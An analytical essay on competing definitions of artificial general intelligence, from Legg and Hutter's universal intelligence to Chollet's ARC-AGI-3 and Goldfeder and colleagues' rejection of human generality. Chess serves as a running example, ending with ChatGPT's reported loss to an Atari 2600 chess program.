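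They compare these models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Its successors were much better, but ENIAC was already general-purpose. The comparison helps explain why they do not regard serious flaws as decisive. They acknowledge that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but say that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence.

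Their claim covers chess. They write that the models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, that someone can pose and answer in natural language, and for which performance can be measured. People play chess, they can write the moves as text, and each game has a result. A model that couldn't finish a legal game was therefore an exception to the claim, though "pretty much" again leaves room for exceptions. The essay also recommends replacing a single yes or no with a scorecard of many dimensions, where chess would be one low score among many.

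However, chess is a poor test of their main argument. Language models train on text that contains many chess games and much chess instruction, so the game is not a new task for them. A newly invented board game would be a better test. Some of the evidence for their argument has the same problem, because a training set drawn from much of the internet also contains translations, summaries and computer programs. To show that a model can do something it never trained on, researchers need to know what was in its training data.

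*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) rejected the claim a week later as the latest in a long line of premature announcements. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but also require adequate performance, so they consider a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, not yet general enough. Much of this dispute is about how well a model must perform, since both sides agree that the models could attempt a very wide range of tasks.

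Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four scholars at its San Diego campus also argued in Nature that AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas still held his view in September 2026 and told Musser that many people who speak of AGI now mean superintelligence.

### Whoever chooses the tasks chooses the verdict

Marcus proposed five tasks that an AGI should be able to do, which Morris and colleagues list: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. Neither his list nor Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's mentions chess. A language model without a body fails Marcus's cooking task however well it writes, whereas Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim covers only information tasks.

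The choice of tasks can completely determine the result. If a system can do 80 of 100 tasks, a tester who selects 20 of those 80 will report a score of 100%, and one who selects the 20 it cannot do will report zero, even if both run their tests honestly. A tester can also change the score by dividing tasks differently. If "board games" is one of 20 items, it makes up 5% of the list. Replacing it with separate items for chess, Go, draughts and backgammon raises the share of board games to 4 of 23 items, or about 17%.

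*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes the general form of this objection. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the test allows, and these choices largely determine the verdict. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, on psychological testing (the approach of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues) and on learning new skills did not. An economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One person chose and scored all these definitions,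 so the exercise illustrates the disagreement but does not measure its size.

A list based on what people can typically do still involves a choice, because typical abilities change. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that schoolchildren who learn calculus or basic programming do things that were out of reach a few hundred years ago, although this need not make them more intelligent than adults of the past. Whether a machine qualifies as generally intelligent would therefore depend on the century in which the list was drawn up.

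Testers can limit the problem by fixing the tasks before they see any results, or by using a list that someone else compiled for another purpose. Nilsson's test uses such a list, and the employment service that compiled it had no reason to favour or disadvantage any AI program. But a list of jobs leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and nearly everything people do for pleasure, including most chess.

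The objection is also weaker against some verdicts than others. Deep Blue could do hardly any paid work and only one cognitive task, so it fails every definition described here and would still fail after any reasonable change to the list of tasks. The verdict on language models depends much more on which tasks are chosen, because these models can do so many things and their failures are scattered among tasks that some testers consider essential and others would leave out.

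## Definitions based on how well a system learns new tasks

If someone changed the rules of chess overnight, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter (2007) use this comparison in *Universal Intelligence* to explain how people differ from many AI systems. Learning-based definitions of AGI are based on this difference. They concern how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for, so a developer cannot meet them simply by training the system on a known list of tasks.

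### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter condensed dozens of existing definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this mathematical, they treat every task as an exchange of signals in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result and receives a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Chess fits the same scheme, with moves as actions, the opponent's replies as observations and a reward for winning.

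The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
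- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for the environment on a fixed reference computer.

The factor 2^(−K) is the weight of an environment, and it halves with every extra bit. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the weights would need some other justification.

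Chess hardly affects the score. If the shortest program for chess, including the opponent, is 1,000 bits long, an agent that wins every game gains at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), over one that loses every game, because the expected reward can't exceed 1. This is why Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score. They rank it below a crude learning program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation, picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue would beat this program at chess, but the program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

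However, the limit of 2^(−K) applies only to a single environment, and chess against a different opponent or on a larger board is another environment. More importantly, whatever makes an agent fail at chess may also make it fail at much simpler tasks. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that can't keep track of what it has just done will do badly there, and may lose track of a chess game for the same reason. If the shortest program for the simpler environment is 10 bits long, failing it completely lowers the score by up to 1/1,024, far more than failing at chess does directly. Poor chess can therefore be evidence of a low score even though it barely lowers that score directly. The strength of the evidence depends on why the agent plays badly, since one that has merely never played chess may do well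 elsewhere.

The formula doesn't set the score a machine would need to count as an AGI. No one knows what a person would score either. Legg and Hutter suspect that a person's score might not be very high compared with those of some learning programs, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses.

### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them, so a shorter program that produces the environment might still turn up. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that calculations can approach the true value but never reach it with certainty.

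Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a practical test. They compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. They argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and then keep improving the tests.

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to design a usable test. Drawing environments at random according to their weights would not work well. They estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. Many simple environments are also useless for testing, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does.

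They made three main changes. Their measure of complexity adds the logarithm of an environment's longest response time to the length of its program, which makes it computable and penalises slow environments. They also require that the agent always have some way to affect its future rewards. Draughts and chess break this rule because a player can reach a position where every move loses. Giving a player more points for holding out longer would fix this. Finally, rewards run from −1 to 1 and average zero for an agent that acts at random, so a consistently positive score shows that the agent is doing better than chance.

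One of their sample environments is a 9-by-9 grid in which two objects, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns. The reward is 1/(distance to Good + 1) − 1/(distance to Evil + 1). An agent standing on Good with Evil five cells away receives 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. To keep getting rewards this high, it has to work out how Good moves and follow it.

The procedure is an "anytime" test, which means that a tester can stop it at any point and still get an estimate. It works as follows:

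1. Start with the lowest complexity and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment of about the current complexity that the agent has not seen before.
3. Let the agent act until time runs out, and record its average reward.
4. Raise the complexity if the reward was positive and lower it if it was negative. The change is half the reward times the current complexity, so an agent at complexity 8 moves to 10 after a reward of 0.5 and to 6 after a reward of −0.5.
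5. Increase the time limit by half and return to step 2.

The score is the average reward over all the environments used. The time limit grows so quickly that it exceeds one second after 35 rounds, which take about three seconds in total. The same test can therefore suit both a fast program and a slow animal, although a slow agent scores zero until the limit is long enough for it. An agent can't do well by failing on purpose to return to easy environments, because a large drop in complexity requires large negative rewards, which count towards the score.

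The results still depend on which reference computer and family of environments the testers choose, especially in a short test. A tester could use only board games, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that this would measure a more specialised ability. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) states that specific tasks such as chess are not appropriate for evaluating machine intelligence.

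### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also bases intelligence on learning but rejects a single scale for all possible agents. He thinks that a measure needs a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to people are the only range we can meaningfully use at present. Within that range, he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", taking account of three things:

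- Priors: the useful information about a task that the system has before it starts learning.
- Experience: the useful new information that it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty: how far the behaviour needed in the final test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked perfectly in training, allowing for what the system already contained.

Leaving out an average over different possible courses of training, his formula is

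intelligence = the average over tasks of (value of the task × skill required × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience))

Chollet expresses priors, experience and generalisation difficulty relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose that two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its score is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The second needs experience of 0.9, so its score is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.6. By this measure, the first system is two and a half times as intelligent on this task, although if the task were chess, a match between the two might end in a draw. The numbers are only illustrative, because the formula depends on shortest programs and so can't be calculated exactly.

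The formula shows why skill at chess need not indicate intelligence. If engineers build a complete solution into a system, it has nothing left to work out, so the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to its intelligence. The same is true if training covers every situation in the test. Chollet gives the example of a program that stores past situations with good responses and answers each new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, such a program could master any video game without being able to do anything else. He concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

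Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it, and could have used them to learn something else. Chollet credits the intelligence behind Deep Blue to the engineers, who could have solved many other problems, rather than to the program they produced.

AlphaZero is a harder case because its training covered only a tiny fraction of possible chess positions, so it had to generalise to play well in new ones. Chollet would call this local generalisation, meaning that a system handles new examples of a task it already knows. As evidence that such skill can be brittle, he cites OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

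*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. Oddly, his definition gives a machine that already knows how to do nearly everything little credit for what it knows, because it has little left to learn. An employer might reasonably prefer such a machine to a fast learner. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the task done.

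### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, develops benchmarks based on his approach. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The two earlier versions used static puzzles, in which a system had to infer a rule from a few examples. The foundation suspects that models have since learned the format from training data. One Gemini model correctly used the numbers that the puzzles assign to colours, although its instructions did not mention them.

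The third version consists of small interactive games called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The testers tell a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The model must work out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The games draw on basic notions such as objects, shapes, gravity and things that pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers try to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Chess would therefore be unsuitable, and Chollet had already cited it in 2019 as a task to avoid because some people have practised it. The designers also compare the games with one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate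 solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, which makes it harder to train a model on them.

Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers consider only games that at least two of them complete. For each level, the benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by a middling performer among the people who finished it, such as the third best of five. The score for the level is

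(human actions / model actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. This heavily penalises trying things at random. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. Counting actions doesn't show how a player worked out the rules, so *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds recordings of people thinking aloud as they play. The leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. It also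 reports that ARC Prize does not regard even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

The benchmark measures only part of what Chollet's formula includes. It limits the knowledge that a game requires, but can't limit the knowledge a model gained in training, which may have included text about thousands of other games. It also counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason at great length before each move without losing points.

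### Adaptation with limited resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang has long defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, including time and computing power. An intelligent system has finite capacity, must respond in time and may face tasks that its designers did not expect. By this definition, searching every line of a chess game to the end would not be an intelligent way to play, even on a computer fast enough to do it. A player with two minutes left who settles for a reasonable move comes closer to meeting Wang's definition, particularly if the player learns from the result.

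Legg and Hutter's definition, unlike Wang's, does not penalize a system for using a lot of computing. It would give a high score even to an absurdly large table of prepared answers, if the table worked across a wide range of environments. No such table could exist in practice, so the difference matters more for real systems that succeed by using very large amounts of computing.

Michael Timothy Bennett, another AI researcher, also treats intelligence as adaptation and proposed in 2025 that an AGI would be an "artificial scientist". This system would decide what to investigate, run experiments and learn from the results. It would not need to know chess, but if it watched people play an unfamiliar board game, it should be able to form a theory of the rules, test it by trying moves, and revise it when someone objected.

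### A chess variant that nobody has played

Language models' training data already includes ordinary chess, so an unfamiliar variant is a better test of how well they learn. Suppose a tester invents a variant in which knights make longer jumps and a captured rook returns to the board five moves later, and keeps the rules secret until the test. A person and a model then receive the same page of rules and play 40 practice games each. Both may keep notes and review earlier games. Engineers may not retrain the model, and neither player may use a chess engine.

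To measure progress, the tester writes a simple program that plays the variant, gives it an arbitrary rating of 1000 and applies the Elo formula. The results might be as follows:

| Player | Score before practice | Rating before | Score after practice | Rating after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 618 | 50% | 1000 | 382 |
| Model | 36% | 900 | 50% | 1000 | 100 |

The two finish equally strong, so a test of current skill would not distinguish them, but the person gained almost four times as many points from the same practice. Chollet recommends this kind of comparison, but only between systems that start with similar knowledge. The system that has more skill after equal experience is then the more intelligent one.

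That condition makes the result harder to interpret. The model may have started higher because it was already better at ordinary chess, in which case the person learned more efficiently. Or it may have learned more from first reading the new rules, and its gain from practice would then understate how well it learns. The tester can reduce this uncertainty by choosing people who play ordinary chess about as well as the model, and by reporting the ratings before practice as well as the gains.

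The model's gain of 100 rating points might also be due to chance. If the final test consists of 40 games without draws, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 110 points either way. More games would reduce this margin, but a person keeps learning while playing them. The tester can prevent this in a model by restarting it from the same saved state for every test game, but not in a person, so it would be better to test many people and average their results.

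AlphaZero's procedure would do badly under these conditions because it needs many games against itself, and 40 would leave its network almost untrained. With unlimited practice, it would probably overtake both the person and the model.

### Weakness and inability

Under learning definitions, a system can be an AGI even if it currently plays chess badly. If it improves at the variant with longer knight moves as quickly as people do, it has the ability that these definitions require. A model that never adjusts to the new moves lacks that ability, however well it plays ordinary chess.

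Being unable to learn chess is much more serious than not knowing how to play it. Read literally, the ARC Prize Foundation's definition excludes any system that cannot learn a skill people can learn, including chess. Such a system could still get full marks on ARC-AGI-3, which contains no chess. The other definitions are less strict. Under Legg and Hutter's, the failure lowers a system's score very slightly unless it extends to other tasks. Chollet regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, so the failure would lower the system's average.

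It isn't always clear whether a system that plays chess badly could learn to play well. A person may play badly because they have never seen a chessboard. If a language model plays badly after training on many thousands of games and a large number of chess books, it might have learned very little from a great deal of experience. But training a model to predict the text of chess games is different from letting it practise, because it never has to choose a move and play on from the result. A fair test would let the model practise and then check whether its play improved.

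## Whether human beings would meet the standard

Nobody has every skill, and nobody plays chess as well as Stockfish, so a demanding enough definition of general intelligence would exclude people along with machines. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that people are not generally intelligent in any meaningful way and that AI researchers should give up generality as a goal.

Goldfeder and colleagues think people look general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and reasoning abstractly, and people can also specialise in almost any field, including medicine, plumbing and chess. They consider both arguments circular, because anyone who defines generality by what people can do will find that people are general. In their view, evolution made people good at the tasks their survival depended on, and people overlook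 all the others. An educated adult who tries to play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven's will fail.

### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Many people regard Carlsen as the greatest chess player of all time, so Goldfeder and colleagues use him to show how far a person can adapt to the game. They point out that, with modern computers, writing a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. LeCun had made the same argument on a podcast in December 2025. "Chess. We suck," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He explained that human brains lack the speed and memory to explore a large tree of possible moves.

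Carlsen's FIDE rating is 2804, and the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 1500 on the same list, 1,304 points lower, would score about one point in 1,820 games against him. Stockfish 18's lower CCRL rating, 3829, is 1,025 points above Carlsen's FIDE rating. Engines are certainly stronger than Carlsen, but the two ratings come from different pools of players, so the difference between them does not measure how much stronger.

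Calling anyone good at chess involves a comparison. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Carlsen is not "objectively" good, but they base this on a comparison with computers. Compared with a program that picks legal moves at random, he is superb. Nobody has worked out perfect play for the whole game, so we don't know where he or Stockfish would fall on an absolute scale.

The example also concerns how well people perform rather than how many things they can do. A creature that was modestly good at every possible task would be completely general, yet it would lose to a specialist at each one. Tasks that people cannot do at all would be better evidence against human generality. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. Even there, the difference is partly one of skill, since some blind people learn to judge distances from the echoes of tongue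 clicks.

### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk added "Demis is right", Benzinga reported in *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis used a weaker definition, under which a system is general if its basic design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He argued that brains and large AI models qualify because they are approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. He accepted that a finite system has to specialise to some degree. He also found it amazing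 that people had invented chess at all, and that Carlsen could play it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but they mainly argue that it would not matter if they were, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In principle, a person with enough paper could follow Stockfish's program by hand and play chess exactly as well as Stockfish. But at one position a minute, without sleeping, that person would need about 133 years to get through the 70 million positions that Stockfish examined in each second of its games against AlphaZero.

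Hassabis's argument would also count too many things as generally intelligent. A laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, including a generally intelligent one if somebody wrote it, but the laptop is not generally intelligent without that program. Hassabis spoke of learning anything computable, which is more demanding than computing it, and being an approximate Turing machine establishes only the ability to compute.

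However, a general intelligence may not need to handle the problems that people cannot. For example, a rule might give a yes or no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts. There are about 10^18 combinations, and almost all such rules have no description much shorter than a complete list of the answers. No person could learn such a list, but it would contain no pattern to understand, and hardly anyone would have a use for it. Failure at such tasks is a serious limit on human generality only if they count as much as tasks that have some structure.

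### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as saying that no single algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem is more specific. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready proved that all algorithms that look for the highest or lowest value of a function perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), also by Wolpert and Macready, describes this as a trade-off in which an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does worse on another. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* adds that the number of possibilities must be finite and that the algorithm must never try the same one twice.

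A related theorem covers learning from examples. Suppose there are three chess positions, each of which is either winning for White or not. A learner sees the correct answers for the first two and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sets of answers. Whatever the first two answers are, two sets are consistent with them, one in which White is winning the third position and one in which White is not. Any prediction is right for one of these sets and wrong for the other, so every learner is right in four cases out of eight. Averaged over all eight cases, a learner that expects White to win when White has an extra queen does no better than one that expects the opposite.

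In real chess, the first learner does much better. The theorem gives equal weight to every way of assigning results to positions, and in most of these an extra queen is no advantage. According to Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, all algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a function's values among its inputs always produces another function in the set. A set that contained the true values of chess positions would also have to contain every reshuffling of those values among the positions. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

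In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for the structure that real problems share. At most one in 512 random strings of bits has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself, but real datasets are far easier to compress. In one experiment, they turned tables of data, including airline delays and clicks, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple number sequences, even before training. They conclude that a single learner biased towards simple explanations can do well in many unrelated fields.

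*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) supports this in theory. If simpler problems are more likely, some algorithms do better on average than others, although a computer can only approximate the ones the paper recommends. Legg and Hutter's definition also gives simpler environments more weight, so the theorem does not make all agents equal under that definition.

The theorem is therefore compatible with one system being good at everything people care about, but it does show that successful learning depends on assumptions that suit the problems. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that a claim of generality has no definite meaning unless it specifies which tasks come up and how often. Suppose a definition requires success at 95% of tasks, and a person succeeds at everything except chess. The person passes if chess makes up 1% of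 tasks and fails if it makes up 8%. Majumdar writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can reverse such a result, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows (5% here). Someone who passes comfortably will still pass after a small change.

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument does not depend on the theorem. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This argument would be decisive if effort spent on one task never helped with another. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but note that it can also hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They expect a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to do each worse than a specialist. Chess engines fit that expectation, but a system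 can be worse than a specialist at every task and still be general.

### Three tests of a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three tests that a useful definition of the field's goal must pass, and argue that the common definitions of AGI each fail at least one.

| Test | What it requires | Definitions they fault |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It must be possible in theory to reach the goal | Legg and Hutter's; Morris and colleagues' |
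| Internally consistent | A definition that claims generality must cover more than a chosen subset of tasks | Hassabis's; Chollet's; OpenAI's charter |
| Assessable | There must be a clear way to measure progress | OpenAI's charter |

The consistency test depends on their strict reading of "general". In ordinary use, the word rarely means "without exception". A general practitioner treats a wide range of illnesses but does not perform heart surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about a word. They reply that a misleading name can do damage, because researchers who equate generality with human ability may try to imitate people and neglect useful tasks that people cannot do. That is a good reason to choose research goals carefully, but it does not show that a definition based on human abilities contradicts itself.

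Their feasibility objection to Morris and colleagues is also too strong. In that scheme, Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, which is far less than doing everything computable. Human societies already have people who can do all those tasks with finite resources.

The four San Diego scholars whose argument Johnson reported start instead from human beings, whom they call "paradigm examples of general intelligence", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* If they are right, a definition that no human being meets misdescribes general intelligence. They also want to hold machines to the same standard as people, whose intelligence we infer from behaviour without looking inside their heads. Goldfeder and colleagues would call treating people as the starting point circular. It would be if the scholars used it to prove that people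 can do every possible task, but they need only the weaker claim that people are clear examples of general intelligence.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. SAI does not have to be a single model, and they expect it to need a variety of specialised parts. They think it will probably depend on self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from patterns in unlabelled data, and on world models, which let it predict the consequences of its actions.

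SAI does not need to know chess, but the definition, read literally, requires it to be able to learn to beat Carlsen. Most definitions of AGI set a lower standard for chess. Elsewhere in the paper, Goldfeder and colleagues limit the requirement to important things that humans can do, which might mean that SAI does not have to be able to learn chess at all. They leave open how to decide what is important or useful.

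Measuring the speed of learning is also harder than they suggest, because speed can mean either the time or the amount of practice needed. AlphaZero played millions of games in its nine hours of training, whereas someone who plays 20 games a day for 15 years plays only about 110,000. AlphaZero therefore took far less time than people do to become a strong player, but needed far more games. Testers would also have to choose the tasks, the level of skill to reach and the knowledge that a system may start with. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that performance definitions require an ever-growing set of benchmarks, but nobody can measure learning speed on every possible task either.

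The paper that proposes SAI rejects Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, although its own definition uses human performance as the threshold. Magnus Carlsen learned to outplay everyone at chess, but no individual would qualify as SAI, because nobody can learn to surpass everyone else in every field.

### Which humans?

How well a machine must play chess depends on the comparator, and so does the number of people who would meet the standard themselves.

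| Comparator | Required level of chess | Would people pass? |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult who never learned chess | None, or learning the rules from someone | Nearly everyone |
| A well-educated adult | From none to weak club play, depending on whether the adult plays | Many people |
| The best human in each field | Carlsen's level | Nobody, across all fields |
| Humanity as a whole, without computers | At least Carlsen's level | Only collectively |
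| Humanity as a whole, with computers | Engine strength | Only collectively |

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term AGI for a system that matches the median human at most cognitive tasks. If more than half of all adults cannot play chess, the median adult cannot play it, and a machine can match that adult at chess without being able to play.

A definition that requires median performance at every task would exclude nearly everyone, and one that requires it at most tasks would still exclude a large part of the population. If 20 skills were unrelated, only about one person in a million would be above the median in all 20, and about 41% would be above it in at least 11. Real skills tend to go together, so more people would be above the median in all 20, but many would still be below it in most.

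*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as its standard, on the grounds that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This does not settle whether a machine must play chess, since a well-educated adult such as a surgeon may never have played. Chess may be unnecessary if the machine is compared with one particular surgeon, but it may need to play a passable game if it is compared with an imaginary adult who has a typical educated person's ability at everything. Majumdar objects that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to have a precise meaning. Testers could reduce this problem by describing the group they mean and testing a sample of it.

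The standard of the best human in each field combines the abilities of many people. Carlsen sets the level for chess, someone else for mathematics and a third person for music, and none of them could meet the whole standard alone. Goldfeder and colleagues apply this composite standard to one person when they point out that an educated adult cannot play like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. Their example shows that individuals are not good at everything, but not that people lack breadth.

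Humanity as a whole can also cooperate and build tools. Genewein and colleagues note that human performance therefore rises as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. To avoid this, Genewein and colleagues fix the technology available to people in their description of artificial superintelligence, which has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

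Even with that limit, the experts would be very strong at chess. Engines could already beat any human player in 2010, and the experts would have ten years to improve them. A superintelligence would therefore have to outplay an engine, and it might be unable to win however intelligent it was. Many chess players believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, an opponent that made no losing mistakes could draw every game.

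## The argument that failing one task rules out general intelligence

Some critics treat a machine's failure at chess as proof that it is not generally intelligent, although nobody draws that conclusion about a person who never learned the game. Their reasoning, the disqualification argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A generally intelligent system can do every task in a certain set.
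2. Playing chess at a certain level is in that set.
3. This system cannot play chess at that level.
4. Therefore, this system is not generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The first premise is the most disputed. The universal version of the argument keeps the word "every", so one failure is enough to refute a claim of generality. The threshold version replaces "every" with "most", so a single failure counts little against a system. The evidential version drops the premise and treats certain failures as signs that a system lacks an ability required for many other tasks.

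### ChatGPT against the Atari 2600

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, wrote on LinkedIn that ChatGPT had lost at chess to a program for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 'got absolutely wrecked' by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match* (2025), the model was GPT-4o, and Caruso ran the 1979 program at beginner level in an emulator. The program looked only one or two moves ahead.

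PC Gamer's *ChatGPT got 'absolutely wrecked' at chess by the 48-year-old Atari VCS* quotes Caruso's post about the game. ChatGPT mistook rooks for bishops, missed pawn forks (attacks by one pawn on two pieces at once) and repeatedly lost track of where the pieces were. It blamed the Atari's abstract icons, but did no better after Caruso switched to standard chess notation. For 90 minutes, Caruso had to stop it from making terrible moves and correct its errors about the board several times a turn, until ChatGPT conceded. When it had the position right, Caruso found some of its advice solid.

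This is one person's account of an informal match, and his corrections make it hard to say how ChatGPT would have played alone. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4o several times since. But Hong reports in *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* that Microsoft's Copilot also lost to the same program, after telling Caruso that it could think 10 to 15 moves ahead.

Hong writes that many sceptics took ChatGPT's defeat as proof that such systems are all talk and no intelligence. In the discussion under Slashdot's *ChatGPT Just Got 'Absolutely Wrecked' at Chess*, one reader wrote that ChatGPT has no intellectual power at all, "which is exactly what chess tests". Another hailed the Atari as "our intellectual power overlord". The joke is a good answer to the claim that chess measures intellectual power, since that claim implies that the Atari has more of it than ChatGPT. It does not answer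 the disqualification argument, which assumes that a general intelligence can play chess but not that every good chess player is intelligent.

A third reader suggested asking the Atari program to summarise a ten-page PDF, because "Cherry-picking goes both ways". Someone replied that nobody had claimed the Atari could do anything except play chess. The reply is fair, because a failure counts against a claim only if the claim covers the task, and people had made much broader claims for ChatGPT than for the Atari.

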